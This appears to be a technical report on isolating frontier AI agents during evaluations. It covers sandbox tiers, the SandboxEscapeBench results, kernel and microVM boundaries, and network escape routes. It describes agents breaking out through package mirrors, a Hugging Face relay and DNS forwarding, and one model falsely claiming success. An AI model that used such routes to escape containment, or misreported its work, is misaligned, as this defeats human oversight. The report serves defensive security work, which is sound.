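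A designer who extrapolates from the previous model and adds a margin may still underestimate the next one. AISI has tracked the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, or grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, a factor of about 5.9 a year. A designer who had planned a year ahead on the November estimate and doubled the result for safety would have allowed for a factor of 5.7, slightly less than the revised estimate. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

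AISI's forecast for Zero Energy also failed. AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. It had been revising its forecasts upward all year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the range and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed, with no intermediate result to warn of the change. If an experienced testing body with early access to models cannot forecast this a few months ahead, a designer should not rely on a forecast to keep an environment secure. Extrapolation is still useful for deciding how soon to start building stronger environments.

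Testing in stages avoids the need for a forecast. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes a version in which evaluators begin with simulated networks and artificial targets, move on to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data, and allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases. Evaluators can also start with few runs and small token budgets, which keeps the chance of an escape low while they learn about the model. If the chance of an escape is p = 0.0001 per run, the risk over the first 100 runs is about 1%.

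The first stage still has to hold a model that nobody has measured. A cautious first stage may also hide what the model can do later, because small budgets understate its skill and a model that recognises a simulation may behave better than it would elsewhere. AISI stresses that even its Zero Energy results are a lower bound, since better tools or bigger budgets might improve them. A good result at one stage is therefore a reason to continue carefully and a bad one is a reason to stop, but neither sets an upper limit on the model's ability.

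The third approach is to assume that the model will find unknown flaws, and to limit what it can reach after exploiting them. OpenAI's new architecture assumes that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised. Even if agents take over a whole cluster, they should find few or no paths out of it. Designers can therefore define the threat by which components are compromised, without estimating the attacker's skill. For example, they can ask what an attacker could reach after taking over the package service.

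Using several barriers is appealing partly because the chance that all of them fail can be very small. If three barriers each fail against one attempt in a hundred, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But a single model attacks all of them with the same skills, so the failures probably won't be independent. Zero Energy had separate network zones, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated endpoint defences, and the Astra models got through in every completed run. Barriers help most when they differ in kind, so that a model that can defeat one has no particular advantage against the next. Live monitoring differs in kind from a static barrier, and the Zero Energy results don't show whether these models could get past a capable security team.

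A designer cannot assume that everything fails at once, because then no test could run. The designer has to limit the assumed failures, for example to the loss of any one component, or to the loss of any service the agent can reach and the machine that hosts it. Several barriers failed within days in the July incident, which suggests that assuming the loss of only one component is not enough for a frontier model.

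Of the three approaches, assuming the environment has unknown flaws is the best basis for testing frontier models with their safeguards off, because it depends least on a measure of attacker capability, which nobody has. Stages work well as an addition, limiting runs and tokens while evidence comes in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) combines the two. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, inside virtual machines and a closed network perimeter, and requires a safety review for each move from research to internal and then external use.

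Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the July incident, doubts that any amount of hardening will be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if their motives stay the same. Her argument counts against setting a threat level once and never revising it. Containment is still useful, though, because developers need somewhere to test whether their work on motives has succeeded.

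### How organisations assign levels

METR's evaluation software has two isolation levels, standard and strict. At strict, sandboxes run without special privileges and normally use a runtime that keeps them off the shared kernel, and the person who sets up the evaluation controls the network. METR tells users to choose strict for any evaluation that can run under it and standard for the rest, so the choice depends more on whether the task can run at strict than on how dangerous the model is. The default is standard unless the installation's operator has changed it to strict.

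Sandboxes described as "strict" also vary widely in exposure, since a user can give one access to the whole internet by adding a line to its settings. METR separately advises having a person approve tool calls in high-risk runs, because isolation limits where an agent can go but not what it does there.

Anthropic moved what it calls its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation after the summer's incidents. Its rule for outside partners is simpler. Anyone who runs cyber evaluations on pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards must follow the same set of practices, starting with a hardened sandbox that has no internet access. Customers who use models with the ordinary safeguards are exempt. The rule depends on the type of test and the state of the safeguards, which everybody knows in advance, so nobody has to estimate the model's skill first.

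OpenAI reserves its tightest controls for "high-risk or untrusted" workloads. These must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, with no direct or indirect route to the internet except a cached service for specific needs. The company's incident report describes these controls much more precisely than it explains what makes a workload high-risk, and it does not tie the label to a capability score, a token budget or a number of runs. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether OpenAI has classified a given evaluation correctly.

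At AISI, a senior owner and a technical lead decide case by case how much isolation an evaluation needs. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its July incident. It then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, and it resumed most of the work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

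The best-known scale for security at AI companies, from the research organisation RAND, has five levels of protection for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* points out that the scale concerns theft from a lab and does not indicate whether a sandbox will contain an agent that attacks it.

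Someone stealing model weights usually has to get in, find the weights and copy out a very large file, preferably undetected, whereas an evaluated model is already inside. The model may need only a short answer key or an internet connection, and it may make little effort to hide. The weights normally sit outside the sandbox, because the harness calls the model from outside it, so a company could protect its weights well and still run its evaluations in a weak container. Some defences, especially limits on outgoing traffic, help against both threats.

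RAND's idea of naming the attacker for each level is worth borrowing, but its ranking of human attackers does not translate well to AI models. Money and staff are a reasonable guide to what human attackers can do, but a poor guide to what an agent can do when it has thousands of copies and can take over a hardened network for $168 in tokens. A comparable scale for evaluation environments would need to specify the model's tested skill, its token budget, the number of runs and what it may inherit from other agents.

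No published standard appears to set a required security level for evaluation environments. The chief executive of the software company Coder, writing in TechRadar, searched widely used security guidance from OWASP, NIST, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance for a way to score a single sandbox. He found lists of threats and frameworks for managing risk, but no method for scoring a sandbox.

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a community project from March 2026, rates seven layers of defence from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, where whatever needs protecting is not in the sandbox. To count data theft as addressed, for example, a sandbox needs at least a 2 for each of its filesystem, network and credentials layers. The project based most of its product scores on documentation instead of hands-on tests. It also leaves out how quickly an alert reaches a person and what happens after containment fails.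 More importantly for this purpose, it does not state what rating a particular model requires.

Official work is at an early stage, and each organisation still decides for itself what is secure enough. An international network of government AI institutes completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described plans for practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", and said AISI was not seeking to impose requirements.

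### One strict default or several tiers

One argument for a single strict isolation default is that OpenAI's trouble started on a spreadsheet task and a search for a protein database. A scheme that reserved strong isolation for hacking tests would have put both in a lower tier. Tiers also protect a high-risk evaluation only if it shares nothing with the lower tiers, and in practice workloads often share package stores, credentials and machines.

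A single default also removes a decision that people can get wrong. To place an evaluation in a tier, someone has to judge the model's skill and likely behaviour, both of which AISI found hard to forecast. An underestimate may go unnoticed until an agent escapes, whereas users quickly notice when an overestimate makes their work somewhat slower and less convenient.

These protections do restrict and slow evaluations, however. None of METR's hardened runtimes can give a sandbox access to a graphics processor, which many machine-learning tasks need, and older 32-bit programs fail on some of the runtimes. On one of METR's locked-down networks, where the system records each program as it starts, a simple loop on half a processor started about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 on the open version. The gap narrowed when many loops ran at once, so the slowdown mainly affects tasks that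 run many small steps in sequence. Tests with human participants cannot run at the strict setting because it gives participants no way to log in.

Strict containment can also hide a dangerous ability, since an offline agent lacks tools that a real attacker would have. The developer may then release the model with too few safeguards, which puts the public at risk. Reviewers' time is also limited, so if every routine coding test requires live monitoring and human approval, they will have less attention for the runs that need it most.

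When a strict setting blocks legitimate work, people ask for exceptions, and those exceptions amount to tiers even if nobody planned them. METR lets users run GPU tasks under its strict setting without the kernel boundary. If such a task also runs untrusted code, METR advises them to compensate by cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval or using separate machines. Anthropic makes similar exceptions for internet access. Its partners start offline. If a pre-release model needs a connection, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

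A strict default, with exceptions that someone has to request and compensate for, seems better than sorting evaluations into tiers from the start. It keeps most of the savings, and any evaluation that nobody thought about gets the secure setting. METR's software already applies part of this rule. An individual task can raise the isolation level of its evaluation set but never lower it. At the strict level, if the software cannot apply one of the required controls, it refuses to run the task unless the user has explicitly waived that control.

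## The boundary between the sandbox and its host machine

A program in an ordinary container runs directly on the host machine's kernel. To open a file, start another program or send data, it makes a request to that kernel called a system call. According to The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj explained in his July talk how the kernel keeps containers apart. Namespaces hide other processes, files and networks from the program, control groups cap its processor time and memory, and a filter called seccomp can block selected system calls.

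The kernel that handles the agent's requests also enforces all of these restrictions, so an agent that takes over the kernel bypasses them all at once. The agent may not need to take over the kernel, because it can also escape through the software that starts and manages containers.

### What an attacker inside a container meets

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* takes its list of layers from a 2025 survey of container security that catalogued more than 200 weaknesses. Three of those layers matter most for an agent that already has a command line inside a container.

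The orchestration layer, usually Kubernetes, is the software that distributes containers across many machines. Some containers hold a credential for its interface, which is used to create and change containers. If that credential has too many permissions, an agent can request a new container with access to the host's disk, and the system will grant the request as designed. Weak network rules at this layer can also expose services meant only for the host.

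The runtime layer is the software that creates each container on a particular machine. Many of its weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as running a container with full privileges, letting it write to one of the host's directories, or giving it access to the runtime's control interface. Bugs in the runtime can also be dangerous because it runs with high privileges on the host while it handles the container.

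The kernel is the third layer. A mistake in how it manages memory or checks permissions can let an ordinary program gain the kernel's privileges.

One serious weakness in any of these layers is often enough for an agent to escape, without getting through the layers in order, so adding an orchestrator to a container system gives an attacker more to try. The survey also covers applications and hardware, but the tests exclude both because application flaws depend on what is installed and hardware attacks need special equipment.

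### SandboxEscapeBench

Researchers at UK AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes it as the first benchmark to test systematically whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. It has 18 scenarios: 4 on orchestration, 8 on the runtime and 6 on the kernel.

In each scenario, the agent works in a container inside a virtual machine, which serves as the host. The researchers put a flag in a file on the virtual machine's disk, where nothing in the container should be able to read it. An agent that reads the file has escaped from the container, but the virtual machine still separates it from the computer that runs the test.

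The agent gets a command line and, in most scenarios, administrator rights inside the container. It can reach the internet but has no search tool. In the prompt, the researchers tell the agent that it is in a container and should escape, but they don't name the weakness. Nobody monitors the attempt, so the agent doesn't need to hide what it does. The researchers wrote a working solution for every scenario, so none of the tasks are impossible, unlike those that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

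One security expert rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced professional would need. Two others rated them independently, and no two raters differed by more than two points on any scenario. The researchers then tested nine models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.2; and the open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. Each model made five attempts at each scenario, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

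| Difficulty | Scenarios | Estimated time for an expert | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | under 10 minutes | high |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | high |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% each |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | none |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | none |

GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Opus 4.5 in 49%. Opus 4.5 never escaped at the two hardest levels, so to reach 49% it must have escaped in nearly every run at the two easiest. Those levels consist mostly of configuration mistakes that a hurried developer could easily make. Smaller models escaped much less often, Haiku 4.5 in 18% of runs and GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

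#### Tokens and hints

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Many runs cost around a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of them. But the trend is an average over many weaknesses, and a single one may show no successes until the budget passes some threshold. The researchers therefore warn against ruling out a weakness just because no agent has exploited it at, say, 100,000 tokens.

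Whether an attacker should use its tokens on one long attempt or many short ones depends on the weakness. In one scenario, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that an attempt has to reach a certain length to work. In another, the number varied widely, and many short attempts might do better than a long one. A tester who limits only the length of each run, or only the number of runs, leaves one of these strategies available to the attacker.

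The researchers also ran GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 with a hint that named the weakness. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint helped both models a lot, probably because they spent most of a short run looking for the weakness. With more tokens, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 learned useful things while exploring and that the hint cut this short.

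#### Models that gave up

GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs, well below the rate for the older GPT-5. The researchers suggest that a change in training may have made it a less capable agent, but its transcripts also show that it was less willing to try. In 92% of its failed runs, it stopped working before its tokens ran out, whereas Opus 4.5 kept trying until the limit. About 46% of all GPT-5.2's runs contained language resembling a refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation.

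Treating the 27% as a measure of skill alone would underrate GPT-5.2, because another prompt or more training could make it more willing to try. Trusting an agent's own claims of success would overrate it. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed to have solved the task in about 87% of its failed runs, and evaluators could disprove those claims only by checking its answer against a secret on the host.

#### Routes the researchers did not plan

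While the benchmark was in development, models found four unintended ways to reach the flag. Two used the virtual machine's default login details, so the models didn't have to exploit the container's planted weakness. The other two exploited a different flaw in the same outdated kernel. The researchers closed all four routes.

The first two matter more for security because they show that the outer machine needs hardening too. Running a container inside a virtual machine offers little protection if the agent can log in to the virtual machine over the network with a published password.

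### What newer results have overtaken

Help Net Security reported that every escape in the first results relied on a known misconfiguration or a publicly disclosed flaw, and that the tests found no new ones. This is unsurprising because the researchers planted a documented weakness in every scenario, so an agent didn't need to discover another. The software flaws they used have official identifiers from 2016 to 2024, and many may have appeared in the models' training data. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model could escape from a well-configured, fully patched container.

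The researchers updated the paper within about two months because newer models had changed the results so much. Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once. The revised paper compares this with 56% for Opus 4.5. That figure appears to be the share of scenarios Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 of 18), since its success rate across all runs was 49%.

Mythos Preview still failed in 14 of its 90 runs, each time after breaking its own sandbox so that it could no longer send commands. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 failed about a third of the time, often after crashes as well. The newer models had 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget, so the difference from March isn't due only to better models.

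The researchers count a crash as a failure because it would end a real agent's access and attract attention. But a crash is poor protection, because in 18 of the 75 crashes they found, the whole virtual machine stopped responding. Any other evaluations sharing that machine would have stopped too.

AISI keeps a private set of tests, but the public set can no longer measure improvement beyond Mythos Preview. The July breakouts at OpenAI also made the more reassuring parts of the March results outdated, because one breakout relied on a publicly known kernel flaw that nobody had planted. The flaw was otherwise much like those used in the benchmark's kernel scenarios.

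The benchmark overstates the risk to real systems in some ways, because it has no monitoring and deliberately includes a weakness, and understates it in others, because the agents had simple tools and no web search. It didn't test attacks on virtual machine software, so its scores don't show how secure the stronger alternatives to containers are. The researchers still recommend treating ordinary Docker containers as insufficient by default. They cite the NCSC, which regards a virtual machine as the minimum and advises putting a container inside it to remove further privileges.

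### Which kernel receives the system calls

*AI Code Sandboxes* sorts the alternatives into full virtual machines, containers, microVMs and gVisor, an open-source tool from Google. The most useful way to compare them is by which kernel receives the agent's system calls. The manual for Hawk, METR's evaluation software, lists that kernel for the runtimes Hawk supports.

| Runtime | Kernel that receives the agent's system calls | What the agent would have to defeat |
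|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's own | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as a program on the host | gVisor, then the host's kernel |
| Kata microVM | The microVM's own | The microVM's kernel, then the software or hardware that separates it from the host |
| Nitro microVM | The microVM's own | The microVM's kernel, then Amazon's Nitro hypervisor |

The last column concerns attacks through the kernel. A container with a bad configuration may let an agent out without any such attack.

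gVisor intercepts the agent's system calls and handles them itself. An exploit written for the host's kernel therefore hits a different program, which probably doesn't have the same flaw. But gVisor still runs on the host and needs its kernel for some work. Bhardwaj pointed out that an attacker could compromise gVisor first and then attack the host from there. METR notes that the host applies its own system call filter to gVisor, which makes this second step harder.

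A microVM runs its own complete kernel, which the processor's virtualisation features separate from the host. An agent that gains full control of this kernel is still inside the microVM. According to Bhardwaj, its remaining way out is through the virtualisation layer, including the hypervisor, which runs and separates virtual machines, and the simulated devices that provide storage and networking. He claimed that microVMs make escape substantially harder, not impossible.

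If one virtual machine hosts many containers, an agent that takes over its kernel may reach all of them, even though the physical host is safe. In METR's Kata setup, each sandbox runs in a microVM with its own kernel, so an agent gains much less by taking over that kernel. This is a good reason to prefer one microVM per sandbox to one large virtual machine for all of them.

Testers can't always choose the runtime freely, because some tasks don't work well on every runtime. Where METR's operators have installed Nitro microVMs, the strict setting uses them by default but falls back on gVisor for some tasks, such as those that need a storage volume. Tasks that use a browser can also have trouble in a Nitro microVM, which lacks the kernel feature that browsers normally use to create their own sandbox. METR advises running these tasks on gVisor.

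### Privilege limits inside the sandbox

An agent should have only the privileges it needs, even when its sandbox has a separate kernel. Linux divides an administrator's powers into units called capabilities, and METR's strict setting allows only six of them, or normally seven on a Nitro microVM. The six let an agent running as administrator switch between user accounts, take over files and stop processes inside its sandbox, where it can still do most ordinary work. The seventh lets it run services on low-numbered network ports. The strict setting also prevents any program from gaining privileges that it did not start with.

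METR's ordinary containers are much more restricted than those in SandboxEscapeBench. By default, they have no access to the runtime's control interface, the host's files or the host's process list. They also lack a Kubernetes credential and the broad administrative capability that METR says most container escapes need. In principle, these limits remove the weaknesses in the benchmark's six easiest scenarios without a special runtime. They don't remove flaws in the runtime and the kernel, which are a harder problem.

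Strict also rejects some tasks. A task can't request network access that the evaluation's owner has not allowed, supply its own DNS server, or add test cases while it runs. If a user explicitly asks for strict, METR's software also rejects any test case that has no sandbox. At every level, the software won't run the agent's commands directly in the harness's environment, because that would give the agent access to the harness's files and credentials.

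Two common precautions are not part of strict: running the agent without administrator rights and making the sandbox's main filesystem read-only. METR leaves them off because most tasks are not built for them and would fail. Removing administrator rights also lets the agent inspect some of its own tools. Inspect normally installs these tools as administrator so that the agent can't read their files, but without an administrator account it has to install them under the agent's own account, where the agent can read them.

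METR enforces many of its limits in Kubernetes as well as in its own software. It tells its developers to "Assume task code can bypass every runner-side check". The runner is the program that calls the model and manages the evaluation. Kubernetes checks the final description of each container and rejects any setting that METR's developers have not reviewed, including settings added by an update. This protects the container boundary even if somebody sends a request directly to Kubernetes, but a compromised runner could still change some storage and network settings.

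Lists of forbidden actions have a poor record. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code. A language model proposed ways around the lists, and the researchers tried these in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile. A kernel can instead deny the underlying privilege, which removes the need to recognise every command that might use it.

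### GPUs and slow programs

METR makes an exception for tasks that need a graphics processor (GPU), allowing them to run at the strict level without the kernel boundary. The container that uses the GPU is then an ordinary one, so its six remaining administrator powers act on the host's kernel. Tighter controls elsewhere can reduce the damage but do not restore the boundary.

The lack of a hardened runtime for containers that use the GPU is a problem because evaluators want to test models on machine-learning research. Such tests may use the strongest models, give them a lot of time and let them write low-level code. Other containers in the same sandbox keep the hardened runtime, so a task designer can reduce the risk by running the agent's command line in one of them and letting it send only a narrow set of jobs to the GPU. But if the agent needs to run its own code on the GPU machine, this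 separation achieves little, and a dedicated machine with nothing else on it is safer.

The best-known drawback of strong isolation is that programs run more slowly. On METR's locked-down network, the rate of program starts fell from about 410 a second to about 35, which raised the time per start from 2.4 milliseconds to roughly 29. A build that starts 10,000 programs one after another would spend almost five minutes starting them, compared with about 24 seconds. The gap narrowed as more loops ran at once. With eight loops, the rates were 190 and 360 starts a second, and with 64 they were equal.

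Both versions use the same Kata microVM, so these figures don't measure how much a microVM slows a run. Unlike the other version, the locked-down one records each program before letting it start, and refuses the start if it can't record it within ten seconds. It also records all data that enters or leaves the microVM and normally ends the run after about 8 gigabytes. Most of the slowdown in this test therefore comes from keeping a more complete record, which investigators may badly need after an escape. Teams that only want a separate kernel can have one without that slowdown.

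### Why gVisor can look worse than it is

A tester might check a sandbox by trying suspicious operations from the inside and counting how many succeed. METR warns that this can make gVisor look less isolated than an ordinary container. Inside gVisor, an agent can create a new user namespace, which METR's ordinary containers forbid. The system call filter also appears to be off, and the agent sees an apparently writable file that can trigger emergency actions, such as a restart, on a normal Linux system.

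None of this gives the agent power over the host. The namespace exists only inside gVisor, writes to the file never reach the host, and the host applies its filter to gVisor from outside. gVisor also reports a Linux version of 4.19, which may look dangerously old to an agent or an automated scanner, but that number doesn't describe the host's kernel. A suite of pass-or-fail checks could therefore give gVisor a worse score than a less safe runtime.

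METR's rule is to judge a breakout test by "whether the host was reached". SandboxEscapeBench does the same by requiring the agent to return a secret that exists only outside the container. This shows whether containment failed, but not how. An agent that logs in to the host with a default password has broken out, but it may have no particular skill at attacking containers. A test of skill must also examine how the agent got out, as the researchers did when they searched successful runs for shortcuts.

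### The same attacks across models and runtimes

SandboxEscapeBench keeps its sandboxes the same and changes the model, so its scores mainly compare models. An evaluator who has to choose a runtime needs results for the same model attacking several runtimes. Testing each model against each runtime produces a table of success rates that can be used to compare both the attackers and the defences.

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of AI agents' execution environments, including five on isolation designs and six on escape tests and similar benchmarks, and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. This is one reviewer's classification of a young field, but it is consistent with the evidence for microVMs, which consists mainly of arguments from how they are built and includes very few published attack results.

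Security companies have started to fill the gap by testing their own products. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the company ran every SandboxEscapeBench scenario on its commercial runtime, Edera Zones, and saw no escapes from a properly configured deployment. Even if this vendor's claim is accurate, it is limited evidence that the runtime is secure, because the scenarios target particular weaknesses in Docker, Kubernetes and Linux. An attack on a planted flaw will fail on any runtime that lacks that flaw, however weak the runtime may be in other ways.

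A fair comparison would give the agent the same goal in every runtime, rather than the same flaw to exploit. The goal could be to read a file on the host or interfere with a neighbouring sandbox, by any route the agent can find. Each runtime could be tested in a current, well-configured version and in versions with its own typical mistakes or known flaws. The flawed versions are necessary because the agent might fail against every current version, and those results would not show which runtime is easiest to get wrong.

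Testing nine models on eighteen scenarios in each of four runtimes, with five attempts each, would take 3,240 runs. At the original budget, a run would cost about a dollar, so the total would be a few thousand dollars. Runs of 100 million tokens would cost far more, and someone would have to build and check the scenarios for every runtime.

Varying the models matters because the ranking of runtimes may depend on the attacker. Many exploits for ordinary containers are public, so a weak model may do well against containers by using them but fail against a microVM. The difference between runtimes could be smaller for a model that can find new flaws, since it relies less on known exploits. The runtimes would therefore need to be tested again as new models are released.

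### Stronger isolation at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved to stronger isolation without waiting for such comparisons. On July 20, OpenAI made an emergency rule requiring microVMs for every workload in the affected research environment. Its longer-term design requires virtual machines only for high-risk or untrusted model code, and it is unclear from OpenAI's report whether the broader rule will stay. The company is also adding sensors on the host machines to detect attempts to gain privileges. These could catch an agent that has taken over everything inside its sandbox and started to attack the layer below.

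Anthropic announced the move of its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to a new runtime, which it did not name. It uses its pre-release models to attack the virtualisation software and find weaknesses. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over the transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside systems. The monitors did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

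On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, and the models could use it without attacking the sandbox, so a different runtime would not have prevented the incidents.

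## Network access, shared services and credentials

Even on a hardened runtime, an agent can send traffic wherever the network allows. A claim that a sandbox has "no internet access" therefore covers every route out of it, including routes through other machines. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection in July, but agents got out by taking over the package service. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes more generally that a workload able to take over an allowlisted destination can reach everything that destination can reach. People who write allowlists usually ask what data could leave through each entry, but they also need to ask what each destination can contact.

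### A sandbox, a package mirror and the internet

Consider a sandbox that gets its software from a package mirror, an internal server that copies packages from the internet. A designer can draw this as a graph, with an arrow wherever one system can open a connection to another:

sandbox → package mirror → internet

The sandbox has no direct connection to the internet, so a check of direct connections would find nothing wrong. But an agent that takes over the mirror can also use the mirror's connections. If the agent can take over every system it contacts, it can reach anything that a chain of connections from the sandbox leads to. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access, where transitive access means access through such a chain.

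The table gives the result of changing one link at a time, for an agent able to exploit any function it can contact.

| Change | What the agent can reach | What ordinary runs lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | The mirror and the whole internet | Nothing |
| The sandbox can only download from the mirror | The same, if the download function has a flaw | Almost nothing |
| The mirror can contact only two public package registries | The mirror and the two registries | Packages kept elsewhere |
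| The mirror has no outside connection | The mirror | New packages, until someone copies them in |
| The sandbox cannot contact the mirror | Nothing | Installing packages during a run |

A package installer only needs to download from the mirror, so limiting the sandbox to downloads causes little disruption. For this reason, GitLab recommends blocking the mirror's administrative, configuration and credential-renewal functions. This leaves the agent fewer functions to attack, but one flaw in the download function would reopen the whole route through the mirror.

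A separate firewall has to limit what the mirror can contact, because an agent that takes over the mirror can remove a limit set only on the mirror itself. Some risk remains even if the firewall allows only two named destinations, since a registry that accepts uploads could also receive data from the agent.

A mirror with no outside connection can still link one sandbox to another, if one can leave something there that the other will read.

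Real environments have many more connections. After the July incident, OpenAI removed many of them but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company's red-team agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all of the remaining services, which gave them limited forms of internet access. Suppose, for illustration, that each service had an independent 5% chance of containing a usable flaw. The chance that at least one did would be about 40% with ten services and about 14% with three, so removing a service can reduce risk more than hardening it.

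Some ways to reach the internet are easy to overlook, such as DNS, the service that translates host names into network addresses. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that on September 20, an agent at OpenAI had to identify the author of a blog post and got no useful results from its search tool. A misconfiguration let the DNS service forward queries outside the network, and the agent used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

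### Blocking by default and naming the exceptions

A network that blocks outgoing traffic by default fails more safely than one that permits it, because a forgotten rule leaves the agent without a connection it needs rather than with one it should not have. Anthropic has configured its computing clusters this way.

METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how its evaluation software restricts sandboxes' network access. A sandbox with no network settings can contact only the cluster's DNS service and the other containers in the same sandbox. Whatever a task requests, METR blocks access to the private network around the sandboxes and to the cloud services that give machines their credentials. Because a DNS service is still reachable, testers have to check whether it forwards queries to outside servers. On METR's locked-down Kata network, the host machine answers the sandbox's DNS lookups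 itself, with placeholder addresses.

At the strict level, testers must name each permitted host exactly. Permission for example.com does not cover api.example.com, and METR's software rejects wildcards because they would admit hosts that nobody has reviewed. The proxy outside the sandbox also blocks the connection if a permitted name resolves to a private address, since an outsider who controls the name could otherwise point it at the tester's internal machines.

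Allowing access to an exact hostname can still give a model too much access. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face publish material from millions of users, and some run their users' programs. Agents at OpenAI had used this in May to build a relay on Hugging Face. METR therefore lets testers restrict access to a host further, for example to one organisation's repositories and to the requests needed to copy them.

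By default, METR's proxy accepts only requests that fetch information from a named host and carry practically no data. It makes an exception for copying code from the main code-hosting sites, so an agent can download a repository but cannot upload changes. METR acknowledges that an agent can still put data in the address it requests, and that a host may act on a simple fetch request. The address has room for a password or a short answer key. An allowlist therefore limits which hosts can receive data from the sandbox, but it cannot guarantee that none leaves.

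### Limits outside the agent's control

A sandbox's network rules do not apply to traffic that starts from a shared service, so OpenAI is adding independent network controls at the cluster level. If an agent takes over a package mirror, the cluster's firewall should still block the mirror from contacting any new destination. OpenAI says it designed the controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give unauthorised access to the internet.

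The September incident happened after much of this work had begun, so the first barriers were evidently incomplete. OpenAI responded with new blocks at two independent layers and limited DNS queries to approved names and record types. In November, it described network and cloud perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet, but in October it had said that running and monitoring its experiments still required some outside connections. The perimeter therefore probably has exceptions, and those need the closest attention.

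Two layers of defense add little protection if the agent can change both. OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries or creating new outbound paths. METR enforces the network rules for its Kata sandboxes from outside the microVM, so an agent that controls everything inside cannot loosen them.

A task's author can also weaken the boundary, accidentally or deliberately. At METR's standard level, the task's files specify what the sandbox may access, which is a risk when evaluators borrow tasks and do not read every configuration file. At the strict level, the task's files do not control this access.

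Someone should also check the resulting network access, because settings can combine in unexpected ways. METR's software does not yet test the network for escape routes before a run. Its manual advises users to read the final list of permitted destinations before any sensitive evaluation. Anthropic now wants the isolation verified before every evaluation, which would probably have caught the connection left open at an outside evaluator.

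GitLab also recommends monitoring the package proxy. Its normal traffic is mostly short, successful downloads, so long connections, large outbound transfers and repeated requests for missing packages are easy to spot. Monitoring works less well for a web cache, whose normal traffic is more varied.

### Tools on the model provider's servers

A sandbox can be completely offline while the agent searches the web. Some model providers offer web search, code execution and connections to outside services as part of the model itself. These tools run on the provider's machines, so their traffic never passes through the sandbox's firewall. The route goes through the harness:

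model's request → harness → model provider → internet

The sandbox's allowlist does not restrict tools that run on the model provider's servers, because those servers can reach the whole internet. METR advises testers to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access, and to leave all of these tools off in high-risk evaluations unless the evaluation is about them.

METR can block these tools in the service that passes model requests to the providers. The block covers web search, web fetching and any provider-run code container with network access. It also covers images and files that a request links to, since the provider would fetch them. Images and files included in the request itself still work.

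The strict level turns on this block only if the operator of the installation has enabled it and the evaluation uses restricted credentials. All tasks in an evaluation set share one token for model requests, so a strict task in a standard set does not get the protection. A tester who sees "strict" beside such a task could easily assume the block applies, although METR's software prints a warning.

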